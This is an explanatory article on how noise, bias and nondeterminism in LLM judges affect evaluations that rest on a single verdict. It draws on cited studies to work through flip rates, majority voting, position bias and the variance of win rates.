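# How unreliable LLM judges affect decisions made from a single evaluation

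## What an LLM judge does and which decisions rest on it

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare the outputs of other models. Developers use one to mark answers that have no single correct wording, such as summaries or replies to customers, because a simple program can't mark them and human graders are slow and expensive. Most judging is single-shot evaluation, in which the judge gives one verdict per item, usually on one sampled answer. People use the results to choose between models, rank models on leaderboards, select the answer a user receives, or decide whether a product is ready.

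*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the method, presented the first systematic study of it, and introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

### One judgment from start to finish

In an example from the same paper, GPT-4 judges two answers to the question of how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. Answer A gives 19, with no working. Answer B includes two worked cases and the correct range, −15 < x < 5, but gives 20 because of a counting error. The judging instruction tells GPT-4 to solve the problem itself first, compare both answers with its own, ignore their order and length, explain its reasoning and finish with a letter for A, B or a tie.

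GPT-4 repeated B's working, including the miscount, and chose B. A was right, because there are 19 integers from −14 to 4. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 the question without showing it either answer, it answered 19.

The prompt can greatly affect how often a judge accepts wrong answers. In a test on ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments under the standard instruction. It did so in 6 when told to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had written separately. These are large drops, though the sample of 20 judgments is small.

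### From verdicts to a score

The example ends in a pairwise verdict, a choice between two answers with a tie allowed. Evaluators usually turn many such verdicts into a win rate by counting a win as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0, then averaging. A model with 260 wins, 40 ties and 200 losses over 500 prompts has a win rate of (260 + 20) / 500, or 56%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) uses this convention for Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, two common benchmarks that compare every model with one fixed reference model. The fixed reference reduces the number of comparisons, since comparing ten models directly with each other would take 45 pairings per prompt.

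In pointwise scoring, the judge grades one answer on its own. MT-Bench uses a scale of 1 to 10 and averages the scores over 160 turns. This takes less compute than comparing pairs, but Zheng and colleagues caution that it can miss small differences between two answers and that absolute scores may shift more than pairwise results if the judge model changes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) puts the 95% margin of error for an individual score at about 1.2 points either way on a ten-point scale.

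Correct/incorrect grading is a pointwise score with two values, and its average is an accuracy. It works for long answers if someone first breaks the reference answer into separate claims. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) breaks the reference answers to 120 questions about office documents into 5,414 claims. Human experts have already checked each claim against the document, so the judge decides only whether the response states it.

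### Three things that can vary

A score of 56% would probably change if someone reran the whole evaluation. The change could enter in three places.

The benchmark contains only a sample of the prompts it could have included, which causes prompt-sampling noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A answers 50 of 100 true/false questions correctly and model B answers 52. Even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question, either count would typically change by about five on another 100 questions of the same kind, so a lead of two is weak evidence that model B is better.

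The evaluated model can also give a different answer to the same prompt, and the judge can give a different verdict on the same answer. Wang splits the variance of a score into a part from the questions and a part from the model's sampled answers. Where a judge supplies the score, the same rule applied once more gives three parts:

total variance = variance between prompts + variance between answers to one prompt + variance between verdicts on one answer

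For an average over N independently drawn prompts, with one answer and one verdict each, the variance is this total divided by N. An error bar computed from the spread of results in a single-shot evaluation therefore covers all three sources, but you can't tell from that run how much each contributed. To isolate the judge, Ayyagari stored the candidates' answers and had each judge grade every item ten times. Such re-grading can average away only judge noise, and reducing the uncertainty from the choice of prompts requires more prompts.

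Shaik and colleagues measured two of the three parts. They collected answers from three chat products three times and graded each collection three times. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points, depending on the product, when they collected new answers, and 0.15 to 0.18 when they re-graded the same answers. They conclude that extra money is better spent on new answers than on repeated grading. That advice fits their design, in which three judges vote on each of thousands of claims, so much of the judge noise cancels out. It may not apply when one judge gives one verdict on each of 100 answers.

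### Noise and bias

Judge noise is variation in the verdict when the same judge sees the same input again. Judge bias is error that stays in the same direction across repeated runs. The wrong verdict on the 19 integers could be either, and one run is not enough to tell which.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) illustrates the difference with two imaginary judges that each choose candidate A half the time. One is equally likely to choose A or B on any prompt. The other always gives the same verdict on a given prompt and chooses A on half of the prompts. Repeating a prompt reveals the first judge's randomness, but the second judge's verdicts vary only when the prompt changes.

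A judge can be biased in several ways. It may favour whichever answer comes first, the longer answer, or the answers of a particular model. It may pass bad answers more readily than it fails good ones, which is why later sections track separate error rates for the two (sensitivity and specificity). Some judges are also stricter than others. In experiments on MT-Bench and a clinical benchmark, *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that such fixed differences between judges contributed more to the variance of benchmark scores than random noise did. When the evaluated models were more capable, the random noise shrank but the differences between judges remained.

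*The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends repeated votes to reduce randomness, shuffled answer order to counter position effects, and a panel of judges when the result depends on which judge is used. Repeated votes from a single biased judge do little to correct its bias, because most of the votes will share it.

### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when asked again, and valid if its verdict is correct. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found a clear example of one that was reliable but not valid. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest self-agreement across repeated runs, at 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias. The researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge that ignored position would have picked the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate differed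 from that by 19 percentage points. On JudgeBench, a benchmark where the labels mark objectively correct answers, its agreement with the labels was 0.289 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Agreement between different judges can mislead in the same way. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three LLM judges with three human annotators on analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. For comprehensiveness, the agreement coefficient was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the humans, but each judge's scores correlated weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average human score. The paper concludes that the judges share a scoring pattern that differs from human judgment. That may be right, but the humans agreed so little that their average is a poor standard for comparison, and their disagreement alone would lower the correlations.

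Some reliability statistics hardly describe the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) computed KR-20, a consistency coefficient from psychological testing, and got 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. The coefficient mostly reflected the set of responses, so it would be a mistake to read 0.52 as a measure of the judge's quality.

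### Why temperature zero does not fix the verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number z for every possible next token, and the software draws a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest z. At zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest z, so the same input should produce the same verdict every time.

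Setting the temperature to 0.0 often does not make a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers, give the same result every time. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, states that even at this setting results "will not be fully deterministic". *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists LLM judging among the practices that wrongly assume they will be.

The best-documented cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on traffic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the routines on the chip add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. This changes the last digits of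 z, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the text then diverges from that token on. A judge that writes its explanation before its verdict has many points where this can happen. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) argues that an LLM's output for the same request can vary because users can't control which batch the request joins, even when the computation is exactly repeatable for a given batch. The paper considers the popular explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, incomplete.

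Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation by sending one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. That is strong evidence for one model on a server the researchers controlled. For commercial judges the cause remains a hypothesis. Ayyagari, who found that verdicts changed at temperature zero on a large cloud platform, names batching, hardware changes and routing as likely sources but did not test them. (Routing here means that some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and other users' requests can affect which ones.)

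Some models don't let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer takes sampling parameters. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer quotes an error message rejecting the temperature parameter.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, point out that fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random draws, makes one draw repeatable but not necessarily typical. They had three LLM judges assess the same answers 100 times at a temperature of 0.25, changing only the seed, and agreement among the three ranged from 0.167 to 1.000. A team that had fixed its seed would have seen only one of those 100 values.

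### Four decisions

How much an unreliable verdict matters depends on whether people average many verdicts before they act, or act on each one.

| Decision | What people act on | Averaged first? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two models | A win rate or a difference in mean scores | Yes |
| Rank many models | A list ordered by win rate or mean score | Yes |
| Pick one answer from several | The judge's choice for that prompt | No |
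| Release or hold | A pass rate, or any single serious failure | Depends on the rule |

Suppose model A gives the better answer on 60% of 500 prompts, and the judge picks the worse answer on a random 10% of them. A's expected win rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, so A still leads, though by slightly less. Now suppose a product uses the same judge to choose which of two answers each user sees. About 50 of the 500 users get the worse answer, and the correct choices for the other 450 don't help them.

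Ayyagari's results show that averaging can keep rankings stable, but not for every judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs on Arena-Hard, but its sets of top-ranked models stayed the same in all ten runs. With two noisier judges, both Claude Sonnet models, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs. Averaging also doesn't remove bias. If the 10% of errors all favoured model B, A's win rate would fall to 50%, and adding more prompts would not correct this.

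A judge that agrees well with humans on average can still be a poor choice for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the judge picks one to return. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* cites work by Landesberg showing that overall agreement with humans can mispredict the quality of this selection.

A release decision can depend on an average, such as a rule to ship if 95% of test answers pass, or on a single verdict, such as a rule to hold the release after any unsafe answer. Under the second rule, if the judge has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging each safe answer, a test of 1,000 safe answers has a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

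## Measuring how often a judge changes its verdict

An evaluator can measure judge noise by storing a set of answers and asking the judge to grade them again. If several things change between the two gradings, the evaluator can't tell which of them changed the verdicts, so it helps to vary one thing at a time:

1. Generate the answers once and store them.
2. Send the judge exactly the same request several times, with the same answer order, wording and settings. Differences between these runs are judge noise.
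3. Swap the order of the two answers and repeat step 2.
4. Restore the order, reword the instruction without changing its meaning, and repeat step 2.
5. Restore the wording and repeat step 2 with a different judge model.

The record should show which model's answer won, because "A" refers to a different answer after a swap. Each step needs repeats because a verdict that changes after one swap might have changed without it.

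Suppose a judge picks model X's answer in 90% of runs when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. If the order varies at random, X wins 65% of the time and the judge just looks noisy. Two runs in the same order disagree 33% of the time on average, while two runs that are each in a random order disagree 45.5% of the time. The extra 12.5 points come from the order. If the two win rates are p₁ and p₂, random order adds (p₁ − p₂)²/2 to the disagreement. A judge that always picks the first answer has no noise, but its verdicts would still split 50/50 if the order were random.

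Small changes to a judge's instructions can have large effects. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) asked a judge to reply A or B to show whether a solution to an arithmetic problem was correct. Reversing which letter meant "correct" tended to reverse the ranking of the solutions. The median rank correlation between the two versions was −0.63 (1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order). They later asked every question both ways and averaged the results, which cancels most of this effect.

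### Flip rate and minority share

The flip rate of an item is the chance that two runs of the same judge on identical input give different verdicts. The minority share is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the judge's most common one. Papers often use "flip rate" for other quantities. *The Coin Flip Judge?* uses it for the minority share, and Norman and colleagues report a "position flip rate", which is the share of verdicts that change when the two answers swap places.

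If only two verdicts are possible and the judge gives its usual one with probability p, then:

minority share = 1 − p

flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

The factor of 2 is there because either run can be the one that gives the minority verdict. An item whose verdicts split 70/30 has a minority share of 30% and a flip rate of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. At 90/10, the minority share is 10% and the flip rate is 18%. At 50/50, both are 50%. When ties are allowed, the flip rate is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the three verdicts, so a 70/20/10 split has a flip rate of 46% but the same minority share of 30%.

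This conversion works for one item but not for an average over many. If the verdict never changes on half the items and splits 50/50 on the other half, the average minority share and the average flip rate are both 25%. If the verdict splits 75/25 on every item, the average minority share is still 25%, but the average flip rate is 37.5%.

The two measures also behave differently when there are few runs. Three runs of a 70/30 item give an average minority share of 21% rather than 30%, because the "usual" verdict is whichever one came up more often in those three runs. The share of pairs of runs that disagree averages 42% however many runs there are. Grading every item twice and counting how many verdicts differ is therefore enough to estimate the average flip rate. If 40 of 200 items change, that rate is about 20%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Identifying which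 items are unstable takes more runs.

Some studies report agreement corrected for chance instead. If a judge passes 95% of answers, two unrelated sets of its verdicts would agree about 90% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracting the result from 1. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.8.

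Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each and found alphas below that mark on two benchmarks. On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, alphas ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. On MT-Bench, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Even Qwen3, the steadiest of the three, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items. That corresponds to a flip rate of at least 26%, because when one run differs from the other two, two of the three pairs of runs disagree.

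### The warning against single-shot judging

Explicit warnings against relying on a single judgment date back to at least December 2024, when Schroeder and Wood-Doughty argued that one output hides how much a judge's verdicts vary. They had five small open-weight models answer 55 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), SQuAD (questions about a passage of text) and MT-Bench. Three other small models then judged which of the five answers, labelled A to E, was best. Each judge repeated this 100 times per question at each of five temperatures, with the answers always in the same order.

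To summarise the results, they used McDonald's omega, a reliability coefficient from psychological testing. It treats every run as an imperfect measurement of one underlying verdict. If all k runs are equally good and their errors are independent, it simplifies to:

ω = kλ² / (kλ² + θ)

Here λ is how strongly a run reflects the underlying verdict, and θ is the variance of the run's error. Omega is 1 when there is no error. The table shows each judge's range of omega across the four temperatures above zero (0.25 to 1).

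| Judge | BIG-Bench Hard | SQuAD | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-LM 7B | 0.68–0.71 | 0.60–0.64 | 0.46–0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66–0.71 | 0.53–0.66 | 0.42–0.60 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.72–0.80 | 0.64–0.77 | 0.59–0.73 |

At temperature zero, omega was 1 in every case. This result is trivial, because a judge that repeats itself exactly shows no variation between runs even if its choices are wrong. The researchers also tried a simpler task in which the judge only had to mark factual answers correct or incorrect against a reference answer. Omega was about 0.99, and they concluded that judges can be dependable when the criteria are clear.

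These figures describe 100 runs pooled together, which makes them a poor guide to a single-shot evaluation. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings, R, from the reliability of one rating, r:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, provide a worked case. One LLM judge's ratings of simulated personalities had a reliability of 0.706, and the average of four judges had 0.906, which is what the formula predicts. (Those were four different models, but the arithmetic is the same for repeated runs of one.)

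An omega of 0.6 over 100 runs implies a reliability of about 0.015 for a single run. Even the omega of 0.99 on simple facts implies a single-run reliability of only about 0.50.

A value of 0.015 would mean each verdict was almost pure noise, which is implausible for a judge at a temperature of 0.25. More likely, omega doesn't suit the data, because it requires numbers and the verdicts were letters with no natural order. Numbering them from 1 to 5 would make a change from A to E count as larger than one from A to B, even though the researchers assigned the letters at random.

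The effect of temperature supports the same conclusion. For Llama 3 on BIG-Bench Hard, omega fell from 0.71 at a temperature of 1 to 0.66 at 0.25, although repeated runs should agree more at a lower temperature. The samples were also small, because the researchers drew one question from each category and MT-Bench has only eight.

The warning doesn't depend on omega, and later studies with simpler measures support it. But an omega of 0.6 does not mean that a verdict has a 60% chance of repeating. A flip rate computed from the same 100 runs would have given that chance directly.

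### Fifty runs on 29 close pairs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, June 2026) counted changed verdicts directly. It used 29 tasks, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, acted as judges and compared each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, and the judges' average scores for the two sets of answers were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

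The minority share, the share of runs that differed from the judge's most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. Most tasks were below that average, with medians of 4% and 6% for the two judges, but each judge exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 tasks. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini's minority share was 56%, so its most common verdict appeared in only 44% of runs. The share could exceed 50% because ties were allowed.

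The paper describes the average minority share of 13.6% as one verdict in seven changing on a re-run, but the flip rate, the chance that two single runs disagree, is probably higher. The average minority share was 2.9% for the 14 steadier tasks and 23.6% for the other 15. Given these averages, the average flip rate could be anywhere from 13.6% to about 21% if there were no ties, and ties could push it higher.

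Yagubyan also varied the temperature, the wording and the judge.

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0 | Average minority share fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini |
| Instruction reworded | The most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (10 tasks with each judge) |
| Other judge used | The most common verdict differed on 7 of 29 tasks |

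A judge run at temperature zero with a fixed prompt can look stable, but the last two rows show that an equally reasonable prompt or judge would have produced a different winner on about a quarter of the tasks. These were close pairs, so the share would probably be lower where one answer is clearly better.

The 13.6% may include order effects as well as judge noise, because the experiment randomised the order of the answers from run to run. The paper's finding on position bias is also hard to interpret, because the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the one GPT-4o-mini wrote. GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 21 of 29 tasks, which could reflect position, a bias towards its own writing, or both. Yagubyan lists self-preference as a possible confounder.

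The same judges also scored each answer separately, 50 times each. On a ten-point scale, the average difference between the two answers to a task was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher overall, yet in direct comparisons they often picked the same winner consistently. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging can exaggerate very small differences.

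Alternatively, the scores may be too coarse. When almost every answer gets a 9 or a 10, there is little room to record a small preference that a direct comparison could show. Human verdicts on the same pairs would help settle this, but the study did not collect any. Without them, a pairwise win should not be taken as evidence of a large difference in quality.

### A study that failed its own reliability check

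Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a judge could predict from a partly finished calculation if the final answer would be right. They preregistered the study, fixing their methods and pass marks before collecting the data. The judge failed a reliability check that it had to pass first, so they never tested their original question.

In the check, the judge estimated twice, at temperature zero, the probability that each of four solutions to a problem was correct. The researchers required a median correlation of at least 0.90 between the two rankings of the solutions, but it was 0.40 across 31 usable groups.

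The probabilities themselves had changed by a median of only 0.0067, well within the allowed 0.03. The rankings changed because the solutions were nearly tied. In a typical group, the two closest probabilities differed by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a tiny change could reverse their order. Only 16% of the problems had both correct and incorrect solutions, so there was little to rank in the rest. The 0.40 therefore mostly reflects which solutions the researchers chose, and it can't be converted to a flip rate.

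More sampling would not have fixed this, because repetition reduces noise but can't create a difference between answers that the judge rates the same. Zhu and Zhang simulated a version that replaced each probability with up to 500 yes/no judgments, for a total of 748,000 calls. None of 500 simulated studies at that size passed the 0.90 requirement.

The team also tried a different design, in which the judge ranked ten candidates. They sent 100 requests and repeated them the next day, identical to the last byte. They required 99% of the full rankings to match, and 78% did. How bad this looks depends on the measure:

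| What had to match | Share that matched |
|---|---|
| The full ranking of ten candidates | 78% |
| The top candidate | 95% |
| The order of each pair of candidates | 98.6% |

Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and the ranking counts as changed if even one pair is reversed. An evaluator who only needs a winner should use the second row and choose the measure before seeing the results.

In a follow-up test of a May 2026 version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus, waiting a day made almost no difference, as 80.5% of full rankings matched on the same day and 80.0% matched across days. Models from three other providers were similarly inconsistent, with typical match rates across the four between 74% and 88%.

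The researchers then ran an open-weight judge on their own server, with routines designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. Among well-formed replies, 98.7% of rankings matched when the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was handling eight other streams of requests. The routines therefore didn't make the judge perfectly repeatable, even on a quiet server. The drop under load fits the explanation that traffic from other users changes the output, but this result comes from one model on one server.

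Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot using about 2% of the study's calls would have shown that neither pass mark could be reached. A team that plans to require a certain level of repeatability should first run its judge a few times on a small sample and record how close the answers are as well as how often the verdicts change.

### What a majority vote buys

Running the judge several times and taking the most common verdict reduces noise. If each run independently gives the usual verdict with probability p, the chance that a majority of n runs give that verdict (with n odd and no ties) is the sum of the binomial probabilities for more than n/2 successes. With three runs and p = 0.7, that is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%.

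| Split between verdicts | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70/30 | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 55/45 | 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps most when the judge moderately prefers one verdict. If the judge splits 90/10 between two verdicts on an item, three runs are usually enough. If it splits 55/45, 11 runs cost 11 times as much as one, and the majority still differs from the judge's usual verdict more than a third of the time. The evaluator might do better to record such an item as a tie.

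*The Coin Flip Judge?* makes the best-known recommendation, which is to run the judge 11 times and take the majority verdict. Averaged over all tasks, it took 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. One run matched it 86.6% of the time, and three runs about 90%. But the steadier tasks needed only 3 runs to reach 95%, while the others needed 15 to reach 90% and did not reach 95% even with 50. Using 11 runs for every task therefore wastes money on the steadier ones and still leaves many of the others unsettled.

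Yagubyan suggests screening every item with 5 to 10 runs, then using 20 to 50 on the ambiguous ones. Starting with three runs and adding more only where the verdicts differ would take fewer runs, but it would miss some unstable items. If a judge gives one verdict 70% of the time and the other 30%, three runs will all match 37% of the time.

Pointwise scores can be averaged in the same way. If errors are independent, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a margin of 1.2 points for one run falls to about 0.5 for the average of five. For full rankings, Zhu and Zhang simulated combining several rankings of ten candidates into one. Two combined rankings matched exactly 94% of the time when each used three runs, and 98% when each used five. Their earlier simulation failed because the solutions were almost exactly tied, whereas most pairs in this one already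 had a stable order.

All of this assumes that the runs vary independently. At temperature zero, a judge often repeats the same verdict, in which case taking a vote requires more runs without changing the result.

### A repeatable verdict can still be wrong

A majority vote recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may not be the correct one. If the judge is wrong in 70% of its runs on an item, a majority vote over 11 runs will be wrong 92% of the time. Whether voting improves overall accuracy depends on whether the judge's usual verdict is correct on most of the items where its verdict changes between runs.

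In *Rating Roulette* it did. On SummaC, a majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) for all three judges:

| Judge | One run, on average | Majority of three | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled model | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

These gains of 1 to 2.5 points are worth having, but they are small compared with the 20-point gap between the weakest and strongest judges. Choosing a better judge would help far more than running a poor one repeatedly. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling reduces accuracy, but the evidence for that is weaker because the drops are at most 0.7 points, about the size of the normal variation between runs.

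The table compares Qwen 3 8B, the highly repeatable but often wrong judge tested by Norman and colleagues, with five other judges from the same study on JudgeBench. To measure repeatability, the researchers sent the same requests three to five times at temperature zero. Repeatability is Krippendorff's alpha across runs, and agreement with the labels is Cohen's kappa. Both measures correct for chance.

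| Judge | Repeatability | Verdicts changed by swapping the answers | Agreement with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.915 | 21.9% | 0.578 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 0.715 |
| GLM-5 | 0.840 | 22.7% | 0.596 |

The top three judges are almost equally repeatable, but one is far less accurate than the other two. MiniMax M2.7 is less repeatable than Gemini 2.5 Flash but agrees better with the correct labels. In this table, sensitivity to answer order is a much better warning sign of low accuracy than poor repeatability is, and measuring it takes only one extra run per item.

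Gemini 2.5 Flash had a high repeatability of 0.988 on MT-Bench, but also a position bias of 12.5 percentage points. Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a repeatability above 0.95 also check that position bias is below 10 points.

Across the 17 judges the researchers re-ran, swapping the order of the answers changed an average of 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. The increase was especially large for some older or smaller judges. GPT-4o-mini went from 13% to 38%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed slightly fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. A team should therefore measure its judge on its own task, because results from an easier benchmark may not carry over. The newest judges in the study came out in March 2026, and the researchers switched off or limited reasoning in models that normally use it. Newer judges,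 or the same ones with full reasoning, may behave differently.

Judges that give pointwise scores can also be consistent without agreeing with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges score 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average, and Qwen's were 9.5 points too high.

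Disagreement among the human raters can't explain this, because their scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. The more repeatable judge was also less accurate. However, the paper doesn't state the judges' temperature, and a setting near zero would make identical scores unsurprising. All the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so the judges' errors may be larger or smaller on better answers.

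Averaging a judge's ratings can improve a ranking without making the scores suitable for a decision. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate submissions to a machine learning conference from 1 to 10 from their titles and abstracts alone. A single rating had a reliability of 0.417, and an average of five would have about 0.78 by the Spearman-Brown formula. On a sample of 232 papers, averaging five ratings raised the rank correlation with human reviewers' scores from 0.396 to 0.482, a useful gain that still left much of the disagreement with reviewers.

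Inflated ratings were the larger problem for accepting or rejecting papers. Single ratings averaged 2.13 points above the reviewers' scores, and 97% of these ratings fell between 6 and 8. With a cut-off of 6 for acceptance, the judge rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6. Averaging more ratings from the same judge would not lower the scores.

Moving the cut-off helped more. Huang and Zhou also collected three ratings for each of 11,513 submissions. With the cut-off at 6, Cohen's kappa between the judge's decisions and the reviewers' was 0.004, almost exactly chance agreement. Kappa rose to 0.112 when they chose a cut-off that rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers did. Even then, the judge was less accurate than a rule that rejected every paper.

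## How verdict noise affects a comparison of two models

A win rate averages many verdicts, so much of the judge noise on individual items cancels out. The amount of noise left depends on the number of prompts and the judge's flip rate.

### The variance of a win rate

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on n randomly chosen prompts and must pick a winner each time. On prompt i, it picks B with probability pᵢ. If a pick for B counts as 1 and a pick for A as 0, the verdict on that prompt has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is half the prompt's flip rate of 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

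The prompts also differ from one another, because B's answer is better on some and A's on others. If p is the average of the pᵢ, one verdict on a random prompt has a total variance of p(1 − p), which splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ between prompts + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The parts add up because the variance between prompts is the average of pᵢ² minus p², and the judge's part is p minus the average of pᵢ². Dividing by n gives the figures for a whole run:

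variance of the win rate = p(1 − p) / n

part due to judge noise = mean flip rate / 2n

*RAR^2* (2026) uses judges' verdicts as training rewards and applies the same split to explain why one verdict per answer is not enough in that setting.

The table shows this calculation for 500 prompts and a win rate near 50%. A flip rate of 5% is about what Ayyagari found for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, and 27% is close to the minimum for Qwen3 on MT-Bench in *Rating Roulette*.

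| | Flip rate 5% | Flip rate 27% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one run | 2.24 points | 2.24 points |
| Standard error from judge noise alone | 0.71 points | 1.64 points |
| Standard error after endless re-runs | 2.12 points | 1.52 points |
| Judge noise as a share of the variance | 10% | 54% |

(The standard errors don't add up because their squares add instead.) Even unlimited re-grading barely improves the result with the steadier judge, but it removes over half the variance with the noisier one.

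The noisier judge shrinks the measured lead of the better model. The standard error of a single run doesn't reveal this, because it is the same with either judge. If every item has the same flip rate f and the judge's usual verdicts are right, noise multiplies the lead over 50% by √(1 − 2f). A win rate that would be 60% without noise becomes 59.5% at a flip rate of 5% and 56.8% at 27%. Detecting these smaller leads takes about 1.1 and 2.2 times as many prompts, respectively, as it would without noise. A majority vote on each item recovers part of the lost lead.

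Ties reduce the variance a little. The earlier example of 260 wins, 40 ties and 200 losses has a win rate of 56% and a standard error of 2.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 60%. When ties count as one half, the average squared difference between two runs' scores replaces the flip rate in the calculation of the judge's part of the variance. A change from a win to a tie then adds a quarter as much as a change from a win to a loss.

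### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Models tend to find the same prompts hard. Paired comparison takes the difference between two models' scores on each prompt, which cancels much of that shared difficulty:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose a judge marks answers to 500 prompts as correct or incorrect. Model A passes 300 and model B passes 320, a lead of 4 points. If the evaluator treats the results as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

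Suppose both models pass the same 270 prompts, B alone passes 50, and A alone passes 30. The variance of the difference in pass rates is [a + b − (a − b)²] / n, where a and b are the shares of the n prompts that only A and only B pass. The standard error falls to 1.8 points, so B's lead is 2.2 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. This gain requires no extra data as long as the evaluator keeps the results for each prompt.

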